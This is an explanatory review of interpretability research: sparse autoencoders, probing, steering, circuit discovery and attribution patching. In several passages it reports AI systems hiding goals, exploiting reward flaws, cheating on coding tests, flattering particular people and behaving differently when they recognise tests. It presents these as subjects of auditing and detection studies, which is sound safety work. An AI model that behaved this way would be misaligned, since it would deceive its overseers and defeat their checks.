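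Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B that could not fully learn their directions. In one version the decoder directions stayed fixed at random values, and in another the encoder directions did. In a third, each decoder direction could move as long as it kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. The third version nearly matched ordinary SAEs. It explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85%, and scored 0.87, compared with 0.90, on a test of whether descriptions of latents predict their activity. It scored 0.73, compared with 0.72, on a test of editing one fact without changing others, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing which language it says Parisians speak.

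These near-matches are weaker evidence against SAEs than they seem, because the third version could still learn a great deal. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can turn by 37 degrees, which is enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the start. By comparison, two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

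The SAEs with completely fixed directions did worse, explaining only 58% and 60% of the variance and scoring about 0.6 on editing facts. They came closer to the trained SAEs on a test of predicting a concept, such as the topic of a news article, from a single latent. At one sparsity setting, the SAE with a random encoder scored 0.65, compared with 0.70 for the trained SAE and 0.50 for guessing. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, a few will match a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict on SAEs.

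### How reliable the benchmarks are

Most comparisons between SAEs use a collection of tests called SAEBench. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked whether SAEBench scores are stable when the tests are repeated, whether they rise as an SAE trains, and whether they track quality on artificial data with known features.

Two tests, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, failed badly. The first starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which every doctor is a man. The researcher switches off the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. On artificial data, a perfect dictionary scored lower on this test than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Targeted probe perturbation measures whether switching off the latents for one category damages that category's classifier without damaging related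 classifiers. When Chanin switched off 500 latents at a time, scores on both tests fell during training, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one.

The most reliable test was a version of sparse probing, which predicts concepts from a few latents. This version uses 113 datasets instead of SAEBench's original five, and its scores varied by only about 0.2% when Chanin repeated it. But even this test was poor at separating similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each, and only 7 of 34 metrics showed differences between the variants that were clearly larger than random variation. Four of the seven measured reconstruction.

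On the original probing test with a single latent, two runs had to differ by about 0.035 before the difference was reliable. The trained SAE scored 0.72 and the nearly random one of Korznikov and colleagues scored 0.69, a difference too small to be reliable from one run of the test. The same problem affects claims that a new architecture is better because it scores slightly higher than an old one.

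These studies give little reason to treat a current dictionary as a list of the model's variables. A particular latent may still correspond to something the model uses. For example, ablating the latent for "short" changed Gemma's answers about first letters. But researchers have to establish this for each latent by intervening on it, because an SAE's overall scores cannot show whether the model uses a particular latent.

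### Detecting a concept

Even an imperfect dictionary might help detect concepts, because a probe on a few meaningful latents could be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data than one on the whole activation vector. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether an athlete plays basketball or whether a tweet is happy. For each task, they trained a probe on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression (a linear probe), that worked directly on the activations of Gemma 2 9B.

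They simulated a practitioner who uses whichever method does best on separate validation data, because trying many SAEs and reporting the best test result would have given SAEs an unfair advantage. They then compared the practitioner's test results with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes made the average result slightly worse. SAE probes also brought no average gain when training data were scarce or when one class was much rarer than the other.

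In two other settings the validation data would have been misleading, so the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression. Logistic regression did better on average when they flipped some training labels and when the test prompts differed in kind from the training prompts. One latent that detected the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 on English prompts, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5, but only 0.64 on French translations of them.

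An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues looked for the reason. When SAE probes and baseline probes both read only the last token of a prompt, the SAE probes did better on 2.2% of datasets. That figure rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, then fell to 8.7% when the baseline probes also had a good way of combining tokens.

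In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar failure in detecting harmful requests, a task with a clear safety use. They trained probes on harmful and harmless prompts, some of which included jailbreaks (wordings designed to get around a model's refusals), and tested them on other datasets with new jailbreaks. A linear probe scored 0.999 on the new prompts. No single latent could fit even the training data. A probe with about 20 latents could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. The team had expected the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

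SAEs lose information, which is part of the explanation. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new prompts than one trained on the original activations. It is less clear why the latents did not capture harmful intent. Smith and colleagues suggest that the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the linear probe was combining many concepts. Alternatively, the model may have such a concept that the SAE failed to learn. The first possibility would leave open whether latents are the model's variables, but SAEs are a poor choice for this task in either case.

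These results and similar ones elsewhere led the DeepMind team to deprioritise SAE research. The team speculated that the field had over-invested in SAEs, but still expected them to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and colleagues allow that some later form of SAE might be useful even if current ones are not.

### Steering towards a concept

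*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making a model include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers. The concepts came from published descriptions of SAE latents, so each concept supposedly had its own latent. A language model gave every answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, while a fluent and relevant answer that leaves out the concept scores 0.

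Asking for the concept in the prompt was the most effective way to steer Gemma 2 2B and 9B, followed by fine-tuning the model. SAEs were less effective than both, and also less effective than the usual kind of steering vector, which required 144 labelled examples per concept. Each set of examples cost less than a cent to generate.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that this comparison was unfair to SAEs. When they selected and labelled latents with a supervised procedure, SAEs came close to LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning. This suggests that the dictionaries contained better steering directions than the original method had picked out. But the need for supervision weakens one of the main arguments for SAEs, that they find directions without labelled data.

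Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar comparison on a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a steering vector for this recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The most effective vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not improve on it.

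### Known and unknown concepts

In all these tasks, the researcher names the concept first. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. They call a concept unknown if the researcher cannot say in advance that it answers the question, even if it is familiar once found. For example, a researcher who wants to detect flattery can collect examples and train a probe, but one who wants to know what makes headlines popular does not know which examples to collect. An SAE offers thousands of candidate concepts.

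Mistakes also matter less in discovery. Once a latent has suggested a concept, the researcher can look for that concept directly in the data, without using the latent. A latent that misses half the relevant headlines would be a bad detector but could still suggest a correct hypothesis.

The headline example also has the clearest comparison with other methods. Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on numerical representations of headlines, selected latents that predicted reader engagement and had a language model describe them. More of the resulting hypotheses were statistically significant than with topic models, word sequences, direct prompting or the same procedure without an SAE, and human raters found them more helpful. This supports using SAEs to study text, but it does not show that SAEs reveal how a language model computes.

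In one example from inside a model, researchers studying hallucination came across latents that seemed to indicate whether the model knew facts about a person or thing. Steering with these latents made the model say "I don't know" to simple questions, or invent answers when it would otherwise have said it didn't know. The researchers had thus used an SAE to find a variable that nobody had specified, then shown by intervention that it affected behaviour. Google DeepMind cites this case in calling SAEs a powerful tool for discovery. The team still recommends building a dataset once there is something definite to study, and considers the benefits of SAEs too small to justify the field's level of investment.

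SAEs can also reveal flaws in datasets, though simpler methods have done this too. Smith and colleagues noticed from a latent for question marks that only their harmless prompts contained questions, and they were unsure whether they would have noticed otherwise. Kantamneni and colleagues used latents to find wrong labels in a well-known grammar dataset. They also found that, in another dataset, AI-written text ended with a full stop more often than human-written text. They later found both flaws with logistic regression, the second by running the classifier over 2.8 million tokens of other text and seeing that it responded most strongly to punctuation. The SAE's one remaining advantage was that a single latent was considerably better than logistic regression at classifying the mislabelled sentences correctly.

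Finding something that a model has learned to conceal is a harder test of discovery. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue the goal of exploiting flaws in the system that rewards its answers, and to hide that goal. Four teams who did not know the goal investigated the model, and three found it. Google DeepMind lists the extraction of a hidden goal among the successes of SAEs, but the teams' success does not show how much SAEs contributed, because the work also used methods that need no access to activations. One of these has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can expose information that it has learned to withhold when answering.

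In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested such tools one at a time. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and use one additional tool before making ten guesses. With chat alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. SAEs helped little on any type of model. With the three best tools, which used another language model to write varied prompts, the agent succeeded in 51.6% to 58.0% of runs.

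SAEs made a large difference for one model, which had a hidden bias against AI regulation. The table gives the number of successful runs out of 16.

| Tools available to the agent | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 1 |
| Chat and an SAE | 8 |
| Chat and a model trained to describe activations in words | 14 |
| Chat and automatically written openings for the model's replies | 15 |
| Chat and automatically written passages for the model to continue | 15 |

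These results depend on the agent as well as the SAE. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. The SAE showed latents related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the behaviour. A more capable investigator might have followed up on these latents.

The SAE tool was also limited because it displayed latents from only 50 generic prompts. One behaviour was to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally, which generic prompts would rarely elicit. None of the tools that used activations helped the agent find it. Another tool had the model write users' messages, and some of the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic. With this tool, the agent identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending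 on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the model.

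## Circuits made of a model's own components

Attention heads and MLP layers are parts of the model, whereas the latents of a sparse autoencoder may not be. Researchers who study circuits try to find which heads and layers produce a particular behaviour, and through which connections.

### The claim and its tests

Researchers represent the model as a graph in which each attention head and each MLP layer is a node. Each component receives the output of every component in earlier layers through the residual stream, and each of these connections is an edge. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLP layers, and its graph has about 32,000 edges if each head's query, key and value inputs are counted separately. *MechRL* (2026) calls this level of detail a modelling choice, and some researchers use single neurons or learned latents as nodes instead.

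A circuit is a subgraph together with the claim that its nodes and edges reproduce the behaviour on their own. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference after ablating everything outside the circuit $C$, and $F(M)$ the average for the whole model. Wang and colleagues proposed three tests. The first is faithfulness, which here requires $|F(M) - F(C)|$ to be small.

Faithfulness alone cannot detect missing parts. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and answers correctly if either one works. $C_1$ is perfectly faithful, but an explanation that mentions only $C_1$ leaves out half the mechanism. A circuit is complete if it still matches the model after the same damage to both, so that for every set of nodes $K$ in the circuit the following gap is small:

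$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

Setting $K = C_1$ exposes the omission, because the model still works without $C_1$ and the circuit has nothing left.

A circuit is minimal if it has no unnecessary nodes. For every node $v$, there should be some set $K$ of other nodes for which this difference is large:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

The definition includes $K$ to account for redundancy. In a circuit that contains both $C_1$ and $C_2$, removing a node of $C_1$ has no effect unless $C_2$ is also removed.

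### Tracing a circuit by hand

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual workflow for finding a circuit. Researchers choose a behaviour, prompts that elicit it and a metric, and decide what the nodes will be. They then patch nodes and edges repeatedly and discard those that have little effect on the metric. For the Mary and John task, Wang and colleagues used the logit difference as the metric and patched in activations from the sentences with three unrelated names.

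Ordinary activation patching changes everything downstream of a head, so it cannot show whether the head affects the output directly or through other heads. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate the two. For a head $h$ and a receiver $R$, such as the final logits or another head's query, the researcher runs the model on an original prompt and a contrasting prompt and stores the activations. The researcher then reruns the original prompt, replacing $h$'s activation with the one from the contrasting prompt and keeping the other heads before $R$ at their original values. The change can then reach $R$ only through the residual stream and the MLPs. Everything after $R$ runs as usual, and the researcher measures the logit difference.

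Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. Patching head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 (9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero) sharply lowered the logit difference, while patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. They then searched for heads that influence the queries of the first three, found four, and searched again for heads that influence the values of those four. The table shows the resulting groups of heads on the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

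| Group | Works at | Attends to | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | "went" | First "John" | Record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token heads | Second "John" | First "John" | Signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Induction heads | Second "John" | "went" | Provide the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10) | "to" | Second "John" | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
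| Name mover heads (9.6, 9.9, 10.0) | "to" | "Mary" | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover heads (10.7, 11.10) | "to" | "Mary" | Lower the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover heads (eight) | "to" | Varies | Supply the name when the name movers are knocked out |

Path patching shows only that a head matters, so identifying its role takes further experiments. To test copying, Wang and colleagues calculated what each name mover would write if it attended to a single name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in more than 95% of cases, against less than 20% for an average head. Another experiment indicated that the duplicate token and induction heads mainly pass on a position. Patching in their outputs from sentences with altered position information reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. When the names changed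 but their positions stayed the same, the reduction was less than 8% as large.

The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the behaviour with 1.1% of the model's combinations of head and token position. But Wang and colleagues left every MLP layer running. Knocking out any one MLP layer except the first did little harm, whereas knocking out all those after the first destroyed the behaviour. The 26 heads therefore achieved the 87% together with MLP layers whose role nobody had explained.

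Every head passed the minimality test, although for some the effect was only about 1% of the original logit difference. Completeness was harder to test because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to check one by one. Random subsets and whole groups of heads gave small gaps between the circuit and the model. But a search that added heads to $K$ one at a time to widen the gap found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly the model's whole logit difference, so the circuit is incomplete.

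A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference. It was more faithful than the full circuit, but tests that removed random sets or whole groups of heads showed it was clearly less complete. Choosing a circuit by faithfulness alone would therefore have favoured the worse explanation.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict that, if the model relies on detecting repeated names, repeating "Mary" as well should confuse it. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of prompts on which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%. Adding another mention of "John" instead lowered it to 0.4%. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit.

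### Automatic pruning

Conmy and colleagues automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It starts with the whole graph $G$ and works from the output towards the input. At each node, it tests every incoming edge by giving the receiving node the sender's activation from the contrasting prompt. It then measures how far the output probabilities are from the original model's with the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. If $H$ is the current graph and $H'$ is the same graph without the edge, ACDC permanently removes the edge when

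$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\Vert\, H') - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\Vert\, H) < \tau$$

The researcher chooses the threshold $\tau$, and a higher value leaves fewer edges.

One test of ACDC used a task in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. On the Mary and John task, ACDC missed the negative name movers when it used the logit difference as its metric, because removing a head that lowers the right answer's logit improves that metric. With the KL divergence, ACDC kept these heads only at very small thresholds.

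A circuit's size also depends on how much of the behaviour the researcher wants to recover. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports that, on the same task, recovering 70% of a fine-tuned model's behaviour took 512 edges, recovering 90% took 4,000, and recovering 95% took 16,000. The circuits at the stricter levels hardly simplify the model.

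### Estimating patches from gradients

ACDC needs a forward pass for each edge it tests. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. If an activation is $a$ on one prompt and $a + \delta$ on the other, and $m$ is the metric, the estimated effect of the patch is the change in activation times the gradient:

$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a m \cdot \delta$$

Two forward passes give $\delta$ for every component, and one backward pass gives every gradient. Suppose a head's output is $(2,\ 1)$ on the original prompt and $(1.5,\ 1.2)$ on the contrasting one, so that $\delta = (-0.5,\ 0.2)$. If the gradient is $(0.8,\ -0.5)$, the estimate is $-0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times (-0.5) = -0.5$, so the patch should lower the logit difference by 0.5. The estimate would be exact if the rest of the network were linear.

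Attention is not linear in its scores, so attribution patching can underestimate the effect of changing them. Suppose a head attends only to the two names, with attention $p = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$ on "Mary", where $s$ is the difference between the names' attention scores, and let the logit difference be $4p$. On the original prompt $s = 4$ and $p = 0.982$, and on the contrasting prompt $s = 0$ and $p = 0.5$. Patching in $s = 0$ lowers the logit difference by $4 \times 0.482 = 1.93$. The gradient at $s = 4$ is $4p(1-p) = 0.071$, so attribution patching predicts a drop of only $0.071 \times 4 = 0.28$. The attention is saturated at $s = 4$, so small changes in $s$ hardly affect it, although a large change does.

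Researchers have proposed several corrections, which give the following results in this example.

| Method | Estimated drop |
|---|---|
| Gradient at the original value | 0.28 |
| The same, plus a second-order term for the curvature | 0.83 |
| Gradient halfway between the two values | 1.68 |
| Exact change in attention, times the gradient after it | 1.93 |
| Actual patch | 1.93 |

*AtP* (2024) recalculates the attention exactly and uses the gradient only for the computation after it. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that the gradient taken halfway between the two values comes close to the true effect where the model reads out its answer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes averaging the gradient over many points between the two values, which takes more computation.

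Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of attribution patching's error to the network after the patched component, so correcting for nonlinearity in the component itself is not enough. Their second-order correction takes one more backward pass. In GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task, head 4.11 had a true effect of 0.765, the seventh largest in the model. Attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The correction can overshoot, and in Pythia 410M it increased the average error on the most important components from 22% to 47%. Splitting the patch into five smaller steps reduced the error to 18%.

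These errors matter less for making a shortlist than for measuring effects. Even without correction, attribution patching's top 26 heads included 96% of the 26 most important ones. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that the estimates for edges matched exact patching only weakly ($R^2 = 0.27$) but still recovered known circuits better than ACDC did. It is therefore sensible to screen all components with gradients, then patch the important or doubtful ones exactly. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) also uses the errors on the measured components to correct the other estimates, which works because a component's error is similar across prompts for the same task.

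### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because the backup heads compensated. This effect, called self-repair, can make an important component look unimportant. It also means that a circuit found in the intact model may omit parts that matter once someone intervenes.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, look for backup heads by ablating each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of heads. They rank the heads by how much the effect of ablating them grows. They prove that activations, gradients and ablation effects measured in the intact model can fail to distinguish a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant head. On the Mary and John task, their method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used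 only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage did not reveal the backups. Adding the heads found by the method to the circuit roughly halved its incompleteness score, from 0.47 to 0.24.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that the backups are dormant. They used pairs of true and false statements that the model had to judge, and varied the strength $\lambda$ of one component's signal. At $\lambda = 1$ the component has its normal value, at $-1$ its value on the opposite statement, and at 0 the midpoint. Within this range, the contribution of most later units they tested followed a straight line:

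$$E(\lambda) = \mathrm{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

If $\gamma$ is negative, the unit's contribution to the right answer rises as the signal weakens. Many such units, which Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights, already opposed the right answer in the intact model. In Gemma 2 9B, one neuron's contribution rose from −2.1 to 3.9 as they weakened the signal and then reversed it. On this account, ablation reduces existing opposition to the right answer rather than activating a backup component.

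Most of their evidence comes from judging statements, but they also tested the Mary and John circuit. Seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the line, all of them counterweights, and the other three remain unexplained. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found both kinds of response in Pythia 410M. As the researchers removed ten heads that retrieve information from the text, backup heads contributed more and heads that suppress copying opposed the answer less. A single mechanism therefore seems unlikely to explain every case.

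The dispute affects what belongs in a circuit. If a head is dormant during the ordinary forward pass, an account of that pass could omit it, but an account meant to predict the effects of interventions could not. If the head is instead a counterweight, it is active in the ordinary pass and belongs in both accounts.

### Dependence on the ablation method

Ahmad and colleagues' scale also shows why different ablations give different results. Suppose an activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting the activation to the midpoint, 2, removes the information that distinguishes the statements. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, which corresponds to $\lambda = -2$. This reverses the signal and doubles its strength instead of removing it.

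In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders measured how such choices affect the Mary and John circuit's score. Wang and colleagues had specified the circuit's edges but tested it by ablating nodes. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit favored the right name over the wrong one by a larger margin than the full model did. Scores fell when they ablated with activations from a single contrasting prompt instead of average activations, and also when they ablated at every token position.

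Even the order of averaging affected the score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging the logit differences first gives $2/2.25 = 89\%$, while averaging the two percentages gives $(75\% + 200\%)/2 = 138\%$. The real circuit's scores also varied widely between prompts, so a good average was partly the result of opposite errors cancelling out.

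Some of this sensitivity is legitimate, because different ablations test different things. Wang and colleagues' averages keep the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to choose between names. Zero ablation removes that information too, so the circuit must also include whatever makes the model expect a name. Miller and colleagues confirmed this on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs. ACDC and two other algorithms had seemed to fail on them, but all three recovered the circuits perfectly once the reference circuit and the search assumed the same kind of ablation. A researcher can therefore defend an ablation by stating what it tests. That defence does not apply to a circuit that matches the model on average but not on individual prompts.

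*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu et al., 2026) reports an even larger effect of testing nodes instead of edges. Keeping all the outgoing edges of each selected node, rather than only the selected ones, raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### One task and several circuits

Researchers usually average each edge's importance over all their prompts and report one circuit for the task. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed two unrelated tasks, addition and remembering which object is in which box, to show how this can mislead. In Llama 3.1 8B, the addition circuit's faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on boxes, and the box circuit's was 0.60 on boxes and 0.12 on addition. A single circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. High faithfulness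 is therefore not evidence that a circuit contains only one mechanism.

They then varied the wording, complexity or subject matter of individual tasks, for instance by using three people instead of two. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. For the Mary and John task, they transferred in both directions for only 3 of 21 pairs. To address this, the researchers group prompts by which edges seem important and then search for a circuit in each group. They treat these groups as hypotheses about different mechanisms and test them by checking whether the circuits transfer.

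However, circuits with different edges do not always perform different computations. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC on a copying task in five Pythia models, using common words in some prompts and rare words in others. The 75 resulting circuits had different edges, even across repeated searches with words of similar frequency. But the circuits worked on one another's prompts, and in all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. ACDC seems to find one of several adequate circuits, and proofs in simpler settings show that more than one circuit can fit the same model.

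The two results are compatible because Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only how common the words were, while Rai and colleagues changed the form of the task. Both groups favour testing circuits on one another's prompts over comparing lists of edges. By that standard, the Mary and John circuit explains how GPT-2 small handles one family of sentences, and separate evidence is needed to show that the model uses it for other forms of the task.

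### What passes along an edge

An edge identifies two components and the direction of influence, but not the information that passes between them. ACDC leaves the researcher to work out what that information is. Wang and colleagues did so in part with their experiments on names and positions, but could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" or what the MLP layers contribute.

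*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) offers a partial reply with ACC++, a method that traces a circuit for each prompt in one forward pass. It analyses the matrices that a head uses to compare queries with keys, and labels each edge with the signal that makes the receiving head attend where it does. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clusters, one for prompts that mention the recipient first ("When Mary and John") and one for those that mention the giver first. The signals helped explain the difference, which a list of heads would not have done. But they cover only what directs attention, not the computation inside the MLP layers. Other researchers address that gap by using learned latents instead of whole components as the circuit's nodes.

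## Circuits made of learned features

When the nodes of a circuit are whole heads or layers, they are hard to interpret because each one performs many unrelated functions. A dictionary of latents does not show how the latents are connected. Researchers have tried to get both interpretable nodes and the connections between them by using latents as the nodes of a circuit.

### Sparse feature circuits

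Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained SAEs on the outputs of Pythia 70M's attention and MLP layers and on its residual stream, and wrote each activation vector as

$$x = \sum_i f_i v_i + b + \epsilon$$

where $f_i$ is the activation of latent $i$, $v_i$ is its direction, $b$ is a constant, and $\epsilon$ is the part that the SAE fails to rebuild. This error made up 1% to 15% of the variance. Because the sum includes the error, it equals $x$ exactly, and putting it in place of $x$ does not change what the model computes. Each latent and each error term can then be a node. Marks and colleagues estimated the effects of nodes and edges with attribution patching or with a slower version that averages the gradient over ten points, and kept those above a threshold.

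They tested the method on subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do", although the nearest noun is plural. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance. When the nodes were single entries of the activation vectors instead, it took about 1,500 to explain half of it. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because each error node is a whole vector and can carry much more information than one entry. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. Also, not all of the single entries were MLP neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs.

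To get a circuit small enough to label by hand, Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until 86 nodes remained. Some latents detected whether the subject was singular or plural and promoted matching verbs. Others detected the boundaries of phrases and clauses that modify the subject, and helped move the subject's number to the end of the clause. This is a plausible algorithm, but the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21, so most of the behaviour depended on nodes outside the labelled circuit.

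### Removing a spurious cue

Marks and colleagues also used a circuit to repair a classifier, with a method called SHIFT. They trained a linear classifier on Pythia's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. On a balanced test set, its answers matched the person's gender far more often than their profession.

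The circuit for the classifier contained 67 latents. The researchers read passages on which each latent was active, looked at the tokens it affected, and judged 55 to be irrelevant to the profession. Many of these promoted words associated with women. The researchers then set all 55 to zero. In the table, the ideal gender accuracy is 50%, the accuracy of guessing, and the last column shows accuracy on the worst-scoring combination of gender and profession.

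| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing the 55 latents | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| After removing 55 single entries, chosen using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data from the start | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data, without using any labelled examples that separate gender from profession. The researchers also didn't need to know in advance that gender was the problem, because they could recognise it from the latents. They couldn't do this with single entries, because they could interpret almost none of them.

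The experiment is good evidence that latents can be useful nodes, but it provides little evidence about edges. The researchers judged each latent by its associated text and tokens, which they could have done from a ranked list of latents without any connections between them. The experiment also covers only one pair of professions and one very small model. One of the SAEBench tests that Chanin found unreliable removes a gender cue from a classifier, as this experiment does.

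When other researchers applied the same algorithm to GPT-2 small, the edges were disappointing. For each of five short prompts, they took the latent with the largest estimated effect on the prediction and checked which tokens it promoted. Only two of the five latents promoted the model's actual top token, which was a closing parenthesis after "Copyright (C" and "question" after "To be or not to be, that is the". Tracing back from either latent did not help, because its strongest inputs were two latents with no clear meaning and one that responded to casual exclamations. Five prompts are too few to reject the method, but the earlier steps add nothing to an explanation if its last step is unclear. The researchers concluded that SAEs describe each place in the model too separately for their latents to be linked together, and that circuits need units that span layers.

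### Transcoders

Part of the difficulty is that an MLP layer can lie between two SAE latents. The earlier latent then affects the later one through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the strength of the connection can vary between prompts. Suppose one of these neurons outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(z + c - 2)$, where $z$ is the earlier latent's activation and $c$ is the contribution of everything else. On a prompt where $z = 1$ and $c = 0$, the neuron is off and a small change in $z$ has no effect, so the connection has strength 0. On a prompt where $z = 1$ and $c = 3$, the neuron outputs 2 and any change in $z$ changes the output by the same amount, so the connection has strength 1.

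Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the example of a latent for Polish surnames that activates a later latent on one prompt. Patching on that prompt cannot show whether English surnames would activate the later latent too, or whether Polish surnames sometimes fail to. They therefore replaced the MLP layer itself with a transcoder. A transcoder has an encoder and a decoder like an SAE's, but it reads the layer's input and learns to predict the layer's output:

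$$\mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i |z_i|$$

An SAE's loss would have $x$ in place of $\mathrm{MLP}(x)$. The change looks small, but transcoder latents stand in for the layer's neurons, so there is no longer an MLP to cross between one latent and the next. Latent $i$ adds its decoder direction $d_i$ to the residual stream, and latent $j$ in a later layer reads the stream with its encoder direction $e_j$. The direct contribution of $i$ to $j$ at the same token, leaving out normalisation, is

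$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

Only $z_i$ depends on the prompt. If $d_i = (0.6,\ 0.8)$ and $e_j = (2,\ -0.5)$, the connection's weight is $1.2 - 0.4 = 0.8$ on every prompt. When latent $i$ has an activation of 3, it adds 2.4 to latent $j$'s score before the ReLU.

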